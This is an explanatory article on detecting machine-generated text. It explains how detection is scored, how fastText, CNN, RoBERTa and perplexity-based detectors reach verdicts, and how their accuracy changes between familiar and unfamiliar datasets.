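# How well classifiers and human readers detect machine-generated text, and how detection scores vary with text structure

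## What does it mean to detect machine-generated text, and how is success scored?

Detecting machine-generated text means judging, from the text alone, whether a language model or a person produced its wording. Both programs and human readers attempt this. The work began before ChatGPT. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, trace it to tools that researchers built in 2019 to detect the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

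A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. After "The committee will meet on", the model might give "Monday" a probability of 0.2, "the" 0.1 and "giraffe" almost nothing. The program can be set to take the most likely token every time or to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark for detectors, cites earlier work reporting that text made entirely of the most likely tokens is less varied and easier to detect. The way a model writes can therefore leave a statistical trace, but a person writing plainly about an ordinary subject also tends to choose likely words.

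Much of the demand for detectors comes from teachers. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, 68% of middle and high school teachers had used one (Education Week, 2024). The group's later poll found that more than 40% had used one during the 2024–25 school year, according to NPR's *Teachers Are Using Software To See If Students Used AI* (2025). Editors also want to know whether text is machine-generated, and The Week's *Pangram* (2026) describes the commercial detector Pangram as shaking up the publishing world. Pangram's *AI Detector* page lists among its customers the newsletter platform Substack, the question site Quora and NewsGuard, which tracks unreliable news sites. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) also describes demand from businesses that want to know whether real customers wrote their product reviews.

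Researchers also use detectors to estimate how much of the web, the press or the book trade is machine-generated. A teacher has to be right about an individual pupil, but researchers estimating a share can tolerate errors if they know the error rates, because they can then correct for them, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) does.

### What a detector receives and returns

A detector receives a finished text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, contrasts this with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator could ask the hidden respondent further questions. A detector cannot ask questions, so it has to infer from the words how the text was produced.

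A detector gives a text a score, with higher values meaning "more likely machine-generated", and a threshold turns the score into a label. The detector can be a trained classifier, a formula based on a language model's probabilities, or a general-purpose model asked to judge the text. Some products return more than two labels. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) explains that GPTZero, a commercial detector, labels text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and attaches low, medium or high confidence.

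A detector's score often looks like a probability but isn't one. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" could mean the chance that a model wrote the essay, the fraction of the essay that looks machine-made, or a raw score rescaled to resemble a percentage. *Who Writes What* (2025) shows how much the scales differ between detectors. At a threshold of 0.5, which would mean "more likely than not" if the scores were probabilities, GLTR flagged 99.3% of the human texts in RAID, LLMDet flagged 96%, and Binoculars flagged none.

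A detector's flag does not come with proof. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) stresses that a plagiarism checker can show the passage a student copied, while a detector has no original to show. Newer systems do give reasons. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had language models quote the phrases behind each verdict. Readers can judge those phrases for themselves, but the phrases do not show how the text was written.

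### Fully generated, AI-edited and mixed text

Fully machine-generated text is text whose wording came from a model. AI-edited text is text that a person wrote and a model then corrected, polished or rewrote. Mixed text contains some passages by a person and others by a model.

Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) explain in *EditLens* why edited text should be treated separately. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, each word has a single author, and a boundary separates the human text from the model's. There is no such boundary when a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, because every sentence combines the person's ideas with the model's phrasing. Editing is also common. They cite an OpenAI analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the writing requests asked for changes to the user's own text.

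Studies put such text in different boxes:

- In one task built on the HART dataset, which *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) describes, a human draft refined by a model counts with the human texts.
- Desai and colleagues count the same kind of draft as AI prose, however light the edit. In one of their source datasets the lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram reports AI assistance only above a certain amount of editing, so they did not score it on these texts.
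- *LLM-as-a-Coauthor* (2024) pools human drafts that a model revised with machine drafts that a person revised.
- Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, keep four versions apart: the human original, a machine text on the same topic, and a model's rewrite of each.

If a detector labels an essay "human" after its author ran it through a grammar tool, one benchmark can therefore score that label as correct while another scores it as a failure to detect AI text.

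### The confusion table and the scores

Once a study has settled its labels, every verdict falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion table.

| | Detector answers "machine" | Detector answers "human" |
|---|---|---|
| **A model wrote it** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **A person wrote it** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate or sensitivity, is the share of machine-generated texts that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-generated.

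$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Recall uses only the top row of the table and the false-positive rate only the bottom row, so adding more human texts of the same kind changes neither. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* measures the two kinds of error on separate collections, because false positives depend on the kind of human writing and false negatives depend on the generator, the model that wrote the machine text. Precision uses both rows, so it changes with the proportion of machine text among the texts tested.

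F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that sits closer to the lower of the two.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

This is the F1 of the machine class. The same counts also give an F1 for the human class, with human-written text as the target. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two.

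$$F_1^{\text{human}} = \frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN+FP+FN} \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1^{\text{machine}} + F_1^{\text{human}}}{2}$$

All of these scores need a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does without one. Slide the threshold from the highest score to the lowest, plot recall against the false-positive rate at each step, and measure the area under the curve. That area equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine-generated text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting half:

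$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{machine}} > s_{\text{human}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{machine}} = s_{\text{human}})$$

An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the detector usually scores human text as more machine-like than machine text. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors on Kazakh, one freely downloadable classifier had an AUROC of 0.292 and flagged 81.4% of the human passages as machine-generated.

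### One detector, two piles of text

Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate is tested on two sets of texts. The first contains 1,000 human and 1,000 machine-generated texts, the even split that many benchmarks use. The second contains 10,000 texts, of which 2% are machine-generated.

| | 1,000 human, 1,000 machine | 9,800 human, 200 machine |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 900 | 180 |
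| False negatives | 100 | 20 |
| False positives | 50 | 490 |
| True negatives | 950 | 9,310 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| F1, machine class | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| F1, human class | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.9% |

The detector is exactly as good in both columns. In the second, though, only 27% of its flags are right, because 5% of a very large human pile outnumbers 90% of a small machine pile. Writing *p* for the machine share, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate makes the dependence explicit:

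$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{pr + (1-p)f + p}$$

Accuracy, meanwhile, goes up, and a program that called every text human would beat the detector with 98%.

A share of 2% is plausible. In 2024, Education Week reported a detection company's finding that 3% of the student assignments it checked were at least 80% AI writing. The share will vary from one school or website to the next. Schnell does the same calculation with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. If 1% of essays are machine-generated, 16% of flags are correct, and if half are, 95% of flags are correct.

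An F1 score depends on both the detector and the texts it is tested on. Two detectors cannot be ranked by F1 if their test sets contain different shares of machine text, and a score from a balanced benchmark will overstate the F1 to expect where machine text is rare.

The machine share also depends partly on how AI text is defined. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) recorded people writing with AI help, so they knew the source of every word. They could then choose how much of a document a model had to write for it to count as AI. Changing only that threshold, between 10% and 50%, changed one detector's F1 by 0.07 on their own texts and by as much as 0.8 on another dataset.

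### What an average can hide

In the second pile above, the detector's F1 is 0.97 for the human class and 0.41 for the machine class. The macro-F1 averages these to 0.69, which suggests a mediocre detector but obscures the low machine-class score that anyone acting on the flags needs to know.

The F1 of the machine class can also be high when a detector mislabels most human texts. A program that always answers "machine" has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share *p* of test texts that are machine-generated, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1+*p*), or 0.67 on a balanced test. Dycke and colleagues tested eight open detectors on whole documents, and six of them had an F1 of 0.743, the same score a program would get by always answering "machine". All six flagged at least 98% of the human texts as machine-generated.

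Those six had not all failed in the same way, but F1 alone did not show the difference. Log Rank, a method based on how highly a language model ranks each word of the text, had an AUROC of 0.825 on these documents. Its scores separated the two classes fairly well, and a better threshold could have made them useful. The classifier ADAL had an AUROC of 0.235, which no change of threshold would fix.

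The same pattern seems to explain a result in *EditLens*. Binoculars had an F1 of 0.81 and an accuracy of 68.6% when AI-edited text counted as AI, but only 0.48 and 31.4% when it counted as human. Both results are consistent with a detector that flagged nearly every text as AI. On the same texts, Pangram's F1 rose from 0.84 to 0.89.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Many evaluations now avoid these problems by limiting false alarms. The evaluator takes a set of human texts, raises the threshold until the detector flags no more than, say, 1% of them, and then reports recall at that threshold. The result does not depend on the share of machine texts in the test set, and it can be compared across detectors that score on different scales. The method also suits a classroom or a prize jury, where, as Desai and colleagues argue, accusing an honest writer is far worse than missing a machine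 text. Jabarian and Imas call the limit a policy cap and leave the choice to whoever will act on the flags. A site removing spam may reasonably tolerate more false alarms than a university.

The customary limit on the false-positive rate has become stricter. Dugan and colleagues set it at 5% in 2024, when few shared benchmarks disclosed the rate, and *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) also used 5%. Perrone and Romano report recall at 1%, as do Desai and colleagues. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for testing detectors, also offers 0.1%, and *NormDetect* (2026) compares detectors of web text at that level. In the worked example, with 2% machine text and recall still at 90%, cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% raises the share of correct flags from 27% to 65%, and cutting it to 0.1% raises the share to 95%. Keeping recall at 90% is optimistic, since raising the threshold to reduce false positives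 normally lets more machine text through.

AUROC can't replace the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, because it averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use. Perrone and Romano tested Fast-DetectGPT, a detector built on a language model's probabilities, on human texts that a model had rewritten. Its AUROC was 0.874, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught only 31% of the rewritten texts.

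A fixed false-alarm rate holds only for human writing similar to the text used to set the threshold. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, thresholds set at 1% on Kazakh human text produced false-alarm rates close to that target, between 0.6% and 1.4%, on new Kazakh passages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* set its thresholds at 1% on benchmark texts and measured higher rates on real web pages. Those false alarms were concentrated on particular sites, perhaps because of their page templates. Measuring very low rates also requires a lot of human text. At a rate of 0.1%, a test set of 1,000 human texts allows only one false alarm, and a second would double the rate.

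## How do fastText, CNN and RoBERTa classifiers reach a verdict?

fastText, convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and RoBERTa all split a text into tokens and look up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. They combine the token vectors into a single vector for the whole text, and a final layer converts that vector into a probability that the text is machine-generated. The three differ mostly in how they combine the token vectors, which determines how much of the text's order and layout can affect the verdict.

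Training sets the numbers inside a classifier by repeatedly adjusting them to raise the probability it gives to the correct labels on a set of human and machine texts. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct label, so the penalty is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. Training can also change the token vectors. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, Kim (2014) started from vectors learned on Google News, where "bad" was among the closest neighbours of "good". After training on the sentiment of film reviews, the closest neighbours of "good" were "nice" and "decent".

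In training, a classifier learns to use any feature that helps separate human from machine text, whether or not it has to do with authorship. Language models tend to write longer answers than people do, so a classifier could score well just by measuring length. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026), a benchmark that covers most of the detector types below, therefore pairs each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count.

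### fastText averages the words

fastText is a classifier from Facebook AI Research, built for speed. As Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, describe it, the program averages the vectors of all the words in a text and applies a linear classifier to the average:

$$p = \text{softmax}\left(B \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\right)$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the vector of the *i*-th feature, *N* is the number of features, and *B* is a table of weights with one row per class. The softmax turns the two class scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

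Everything before the softmax is linear, which allows a simpler reading of the formula. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) shows that any fastText classifier has an equivalent whose word vectors are no longer than the number of classes. With two classes, each word adds one number to the "machine" score and one to the "human" score, and only the difference matters. Each word in effect casts a fixed vote *v*ᵢ:

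$$p_{\text{machine}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar v}}, \qquad \bar v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

Single words carry no information about order, so fastText also gives vectors to n-grams, which are runs of *n* adjacent words. Suppose training has produced these votes for the words and two-word runs (bigrams) in "it is worth noting":

| it | is | worth | noting | it is | is worth | worth noting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
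| −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

The votes add up to 4.9, so the average over seven features is 0.7 and the probability of "machine" is 0.67. Reordering the words as "noting it is worth" replaces the bigram "worth noting" with "noting it". If "noting it" has a vote of 0, the average falls to 0.29 and the probability to 0.57. A version without bigrams would give both word orders the same probability.

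There are too many possible n-grams to store a separate vector for each. Joulin and colleagues use hashing, in which a fixed rule assigns every n-gram to one of a limited number of slots (10 million when they used only bigrams), so unrelated n-grams sometimes share a vector. With bigrams, one pass over the training data took one to ten seconds on an ordinary processor for each of their eight sentiment datasets, while a character-based CNN took hours or days.

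This simple method ignores word order beyond the length of its n-grams. It gives a word the same score in every context, although neighbouring words can form an n-gram that has its own score. Because the method averages these scores, one strongly indicative phrase has little effect in a long text. In a text with 1,000 features, the 2.9 for "worth noting" moves the average by only 0.003.

Layout can affect the score only if bullets and line breaks are kept as tokens, and preprocessing often removes them. In *Beyond Turing*, Adilazuarda (2023) removed special characters and all non-ASCII characters before computing fastText vectors. This would delete a typographic bullet or a long dash before any classifier could use it.

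### A CNN keeps the strongest match

A CNN slides small pattern detectors, called filters, along the text. In Kim's design a filter covers a window of *h* neighbouring words. At each position it multiplies the word vectors in the window by its own weights, adds the results and a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function *f*:

$$c_i = f(\mathbf{w}\cdot \mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1} + b), \qquad \hat c = \max_i c_i$$

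The second formula is max pooling, which keeps only the largest of a filter's responses along the text. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) describes this as retaining the most salient information across window positions, and mentions averaging as the next most common choice.

Suppose a three-word filter responds to stock phrases. For "it is worth noting that", it might return 0.3 for "it is worth", 2.1 for "is worth noting" and 1.4 for "worth noting that". Pooling keeps only the highest value, 2.1. Unlike a fastText n-gram, the filter works on vectors, so "is worth mentioning" can also score high if the vectors for "mentioning" and "noting" are close.

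The CNN in *Detecting the Machine* follows Kim's plan:

1. It reads the first 256 tokens of the text and gives each a vector of 128 numbers, from a vocabulary of 30,000.
2. Four groups of filters run side by side, with windows of 2, 3, 4 and 5 tokens. Each group has 128 filters.
3. Max pooling reduces each filter to one number, which makes 512 numbers for the whole text.
4. Two further layers reduce the 512 numbers to 256 and then to a single score. A sigmoid, the same S-shaped function as in the fastText example, maps the score to a value between 0 and 1.

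The network has fewer than 5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The vocabulary table contains 3.84 million of them, and the filters together contain about 230,000.

Pooling discards the position and number of matches. The 2.1 in the example would be the same if the phrase opened the text, closed it or appeared ten times. If the tokeniser keeps line breaks and hyphens, a filter can respond to the start of a list item, but its pooled value is the same for one item as for twelve. The last layers can detect that two patterns both occur in the text, but not which came first. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) notes that a single convolutional layer with a short window does not connect all pairs of positions. Connecting distant words takes a stack of such layers, and this CNN has only one.

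### RoBERTa relates every token to every other

RoBERTa is a transformer, the type of network that Vaswani and colleagues introduced. Its central operation is attention, which rebuilds each token's vector as a weighted mixture of vectors from the whole text. Take the sentence "Mrs Okafor opened the shop because she needed work". To update the vector for "she", the network computes how well "she" matches each token in the sentence and uses the results as weights. If "Okafor" gets a weight of 0.6, it contributes 60% of the mixture, and the new vector for "she" carries information about who "she" is.

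To do this, the network derives three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The match between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up. A softmax turns the matches into weights, and the weights mix the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

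*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d*ₖ is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by √*d*ₖ stops the matches from growing too large. The standard RoBERTa model performs this operation 12 times in parallel, with different learned weights, in each of its 12 layers. Attention alone would ignore word order, so the model adds a vector for each token's position before the first layer.

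RoBERTa is trained in two rounds, a procedure that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) established in *BERT* for its predecessor. In the first round, pretraining, the network learns to fill gaps in ordinary text. The training program selects 15% of the tokens and hides most of them, and the network predicts the originals from the words on both sides. The text doesn't need to be labelled as human or machine. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's architecture but trained it for longer, on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, and dropped a second exercise, which was to predict whether two passages belonged together. They also built the vocabulary from bytes, the basic units of digital text, so the tokeniser can encode any input without preprocessing. Bullets, line breaks and emoji can therefore reach the network unless they were removed beforehand.

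The second round of training, fine-tuning, turns this general-purpose network into a detector. Every text starts with a special token, and that token's vector after the last layer, 768 numbers long, serves as a summary of the whole text. A new two-class layer, the head, converts the summary into scores for "human" and "machine", and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In Devlin and colleagues' design, a two-class head has 1,536 weights. Fine-tuning has to adjust the entire network of about 125 million parameters along with the head because, as Devlin and colleagues point out, the summary vector means little beforehand.

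Baidya and colleagues went through their training texts only once, in batches of 32. With about 37,000 texts in their larger dataset, training made just over a thousand small adjustments to the model, so most of what the finished detector encodes about English comes from pretraining. The detector classifies each text in a single pass through the network, which ends by converting a summary vector into class probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the same process for fast classifiers generally.

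OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) found that a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a gap-filling model, recognised GPT-2's output more accurately than a fine-tuned GPT-2 of the same capacity. This contradicted *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), which introduced the fake news generator GROVER and argued that the best detector of a generator's text is the generator itself. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020), a survey, suggests that RoBERTa has the advantage because it reads in both directions, while GPT-2 processes each word using only the words before it. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in their pretraining and tokenisers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading direction.

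RoBERTa's main limitation is that it accepts at most 512 tokens, about 360 English words by the conversion in OpenAI's report. Within that span, it can relate an opening sentence to a closing one or detect that every paragraph begins the same way. Anything later has no effect on the score unless the user splits the text and runs the detector on each part. OpenAI's team found that combining the verdicts on several sections improved accuracy slightly.

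The designs of the three classifiers imply different reactions to the same edit:

| Edit | fastText with bigrams | CNN of *Detecting the Machine* | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two paragraphs in a 200-word text | Only the bigrams at the joins change | Only the windows at the joins change | Any part of the calculation can change |
| Repeat a telling phrase five times | Every repeat enters the average | The matching filter keeps the same maximum | The score can change |
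| Add a page to the end of a 600-word text | The new words enter the average | No effect | No effect |

Several later detectors are fine-tuned in the same way but use a different pretrained network. Baidya and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, which compresses BERT into six layers and about 66 million parameters. They tested ELECTRA too, which is pretrained to detect which tokens a smaller network has replaced, so it learns from every token rather than the 15% used in BERT. DeBERTa-v3 is pretrained on a similar task and gives each token separate vectors for its content and its relative position.

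### Hand-made style features

Other detectors start from measurements that researchers choose in advance. Adilazuarda used four: average word length, average sentence length, the share of distinct words, and the share of words that occur more than once. Baidya and colleagues began with 22 features, including comma density, contractions and variation in sentence length. They then expanded the set to more than 60 by adding readability formulas, parts of speech, the depth of each sentence's grammatical tree and the frequency of phrases such as "in summary".

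A classifier's features should be ones that there is reason to expect will differ between human and machine text. In *Feature-based detection of automated language models*, Fröhling and Zubiaga (2021) based theirs on known flaws of the generators of that time. Earlier studies had found that language models kept repeating a name where a person would switch to "she" or "the minister". Fröhling and Zubiaga therefore measured chains of different expressions that refer to the same person or thing, and expected machine text to have fewer and shorter chains. They also counted very common words, because generators that favour likely words overuse them.

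A standard classifier then combines the measurements. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight and adds them up, much like the votes in fastText. XGBoost, which Baidya and colleagues also used, builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. These detectors can use structure over any distance, since a feature can count list items or compare the first paragraph with the last. But they miss anything their features don't measure, and a feature based on the flaws of one generation of models can stop working when a new generator no longer has them. The user can check which measurements drove a verdict, and Fröhling and Zubiaga stress that the method needs no expensive language model.

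### Perplexity scores

Perplexity detectors use a language model as a measuring instrument. The detector runs the model over the finished text and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-likelihood, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

$$\ell = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T}{T}, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{-\ell}$$

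Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first token, *p*₂ that of the second, and so on to the last of the *T* tokens. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8. If the last token is instead a surprising one with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to 11.2. Machine text usually has a lower perplexity than human text. Using the smallest GPT-2 to measure perplexity, Baidya and colleagues found a median of 11 for ChatGPT's answers and 44 for people's answers to the same questions. These detectors are called zero-shot because they need no labelled training texts, although someone still has to choose a threshold.

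*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) uses each word's rank as well as its probability. It colours a word green if it was among the model's ten most likely choices at that point, yellow if it was in the top 100, red if it was in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. The method relies on generators choosing mostly high-ranked words. In the paper's samples, human texts used words from outside GPT-2's top 100 about 2.4 times as often as generated texts did. The colours were meant for human readers, but a simple classifier can also use the share of words in each colour.

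*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness of raw perplexity called the capybara problem. If a user asks a model for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the output will be very unpredictable to a detector that doesn't have the prompt, so it gets a high perplexity and passes as human. Newer scores correct for this by comparing how unpredictable the text is with how unpredictable a model's own choices would have been at the same points.

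Fast-DetectGPT makes the comparison by subtraction. Its predecessor, DetectGPT, produced around a hundred slightly altered versions of a text and checked whether the original was more probable than the variants. That took a separate run of the model for each variant. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, instead leave the text as it is and draw alternative tokens at every position from the model's predictions:

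$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

Here μ̃ is the average log-probability of the alternatives and σ̃ is their spread. In the paper's tests, machine texts scored around 3 and human texts near 0, and the method ran about 340 times as fast as DetectGPT.

Binoculars makes the comparison by division, using two closely related models:

$$B = \frac{\log \text{PPL}_{M_1}(s)}{\log \text{X-PPL}_{M_1,M_2}(s)}$$

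The numerator measures how improbable the text is under one model. The denominator, the cross-perplexity, measures how improbable one model's predictions are under the other, averaged over the same text. A passage about an astrophysicist capybara raises both, so the ratio stays low. GPT-4's passage on this subject had a ratio of 0.73, below Hans and colleagues' threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly labelled it as machine-generated. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of disaster-related social media posts, reverses the sign so that a higher score means the text is more likely to be machine-generated.

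Word order and layout affect these scores because each token's probability depends on the text before it, including line breaks. But the average doesn't show where the improbable tokens were. Baidya and colleagues recovered part of that information by computing perplexity for each sentence and adding its relative variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) to their style features. Four sentences with perplexities of 9, 10, 10 and 11 have a relative variation of 0.07, while 5, 8, 17 and 30 give 0.65. The lower value is more typical of machine text.

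Researchers can also swap in a newer measuring model without retraining anything. *SPADE* (November 2026) still uses Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT as comparison methods, and runs both with the original Falcon models from Binoculars and with newer pairs from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families.

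## How well do the classifiers score on familiar and unfamiliar text?

A classifier's accuracy depends on how closely the test texts resemble the labelled texts it was trained on. An in-domain test uses the same kind of writing and the same language model as the training set, while an out-of-domain test changes one or both. Many classifiers classify more than 95% of texts correctly in-domain, but their accuracy can fall close to chance when the texts come from another website or another model.

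### Early detectors for Grover and GPT-2

Grover generates fake news articles to fit a given headline, date, author and website. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained fastText, BERT, GPT-2 and Grover itself to detect Grover's articles, using the same 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-generated articles for each. They tested each detector on 8,000 more articles, half of them human-written, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

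| Detector (parameters) | Articles by the smallest Grover (124M) | By the middle one (355M) | By the largest (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText (11M) | 70.0% | 65.4% | 63.8% |
| BERT-Base (110M) | 82.0% | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| BERT-Large (340M) | 93.7% | 78.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-2 (355M) | 88.0% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| Grover (355M) | 98.7% | 91.0% | 79.5% |
| Grover (1.5B) | 99.8% | 98.7% | 91.6% |

These figures are close to a worst case, because Zellers and colleagues reported the sampling setting that made detection hardest on a validation set for each pairing of detector and generator. Every detector did worse against larger generators. Against the largest Grover, BERT-Large scored only about four points higher than fastText, which has about a thirtieth of its parameters.

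Grover's advantage as a detector may be smaller in practice. The detector started from a snapshot of the generator's own training, taken after 700,000 of its 800,000 steps, so it began as nearly the same model. Detectors in use would rarely be so similar to the generator.

Zellers and colleagues attribute the advantage to how Grover picked its words. At each step it drew only from the most likely words, which together made up a share *p* of the probability, such as 96%. People sometimes use words outside that set. If each word of a human text has a probability *p* of falling in the set, the chance that all *n* words do is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.96, that is 1.7% for 100 words and about one in 700 million for 500 words. A long article without a single unlikely word is thus strong evidence of a machine, but a detector can use that evidence only if it can tell which words the generator would have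 excluded. BERT's probabilities differ from Grover's, so BERT has a harder time detecting that those words are missing.

In an easier version of the test, the detector was given a human and a machine article with the same headline and had to score the machine article higher. Accuracy was higher than when the detectors labelled single articles, rising from 91.6% to 98.8% for the largest Grover and from 63.8% to 73.0% for fastText.

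Accuracy also depended on how familiar the classifier was with the generator. When the training set included only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover model, accuracy stayed around 50%. Adding articles from the middle-sized model to bring the total to 5,000 raised accuracy to about 78%, compared with 92% when all 5,000 came from the largest.

*Who Writes What* used both the base and large versions of OpenAI's RoBERTa detector for GPT-2. The survey *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* found that a RoBERTa detector had to be fine-tuned on several thousand examples of each class to reliably separate GPT-2's Amazon reviews from real ones. The survey then examined 100 generated reviews that had passed as human. Four mentioned things unrelated to the product, an error that an attentive reader could catch.

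### Two datasets and a grid of tests

In March 2026, Baidya and colleagues published a benchmark in which they trained each classifier on one dataset and tested it on that dataset and another. The first dataset, HC3, pairs human answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Its 23,363 pairs cover finance, medicine, computer science, general knowledge and questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The second dataset, ELI5, takes 15,000 questions and human answers from the same forum and adds answers by Mistral-7B, a small open model.

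Matching the human and machine answers by length should stop classifiers from flagging answers just because they are long, a shortcut that would fail if someone asked the model for a short answer. An earlier study, *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), instead used passages that were all 192 tokens long to compare BERT with simpler classifiers.

Matching the answers by length may have had less effect than it seems, because it removed only 516 of HC3's 46,726 texts and 1,422 of ELI5's 30,000. The classifiers see one text at a time, so pairing the answers differently matters only if texts drop out. Unless the team used some machine answers more than once, removing so few texts can't have changed the spread of lengths much. Either the human and machine answers were already similar in length, or part of the difference remains.

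In the ELI5 set, a classifier could also learn to identify Mistral's answers by their cut-off endings. Mistral could write at most 150 tokens, or roughly 105 words, per answer, and an answer that reached the limit would stop mid-sentence.

The grid below gives the AUROC and accuracy for each combination. "HC3 → ELI5" means training on HC3 and testing on ELI5. All accuracies use a threshold of 0.5.

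| Detector | HC3 → HC3 | ELI5 → ELI5 | HC3 → ELI5 | ELI5 → HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | >0.999, 97% | >0.999, 96% | 0.974, 80% | 0.966, 90% |
| CNN | >0.999, 99% | 0.998, 97% | 0.830, 71% | 0.843, 69% |
| BERT | 0.995, 90% | 0.994, 94% | 0.949, 84% | 0.908, 85% |
| DistilBERT | 0.997, 95% | 0.998, 97% | 0.958, 88% | 0.931, 87% |
| ELECTRA | 0.997, 86% | 0.998, 96% | 0.960, 85% | 0.932, 88% |
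| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.991, 89% | 0.953, 78% | 0.876, 57% | 0.889, 77% |
| XGBoost on style features | >0.999, 99% | 0.997, 97% | 0.863, 73% | 0.904, 73% |

On familiar text, the small CNN and XGBoost with its hand-made measurements do as well as the much larger RoBERTa. RoBERTa's extra size and pretraining help only on the other dataset, where it still ranks texts well and the two smaller systems don't. A random forest, a simpler classifier that combines many decision trees, did worst of all. Using the 22 basic style features, it had an AUROC of 0.962 on ELI5 but 0.634 when trained on ELI5 and tested on HC3.

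### Ranking failures and misplaced thresholds

A detector can fail on new text because its threshold is in the wrong place or because it scores some human texts above machine texts. Suppose three human texts score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, and three machine texts score 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. A threshold of 0.5 wrongly flags two of the human texts, although a threshold of 0.85 would separate the groups perfectly. If the machine texts had scored 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 instead, no threshold would separate the groups. Comparing the AUROC, which measures ranking, with the accuracy, which depends on the threshold, shows which failure has occurred.

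The average scores show in which direction each classifier erred:

| Training → test | RoBERTa, human texts | RoBERTa, machine texts | CNN, human texts | CNN, machine texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 → HC3 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| HC3 → ELI5 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| ELI5 → HC3 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

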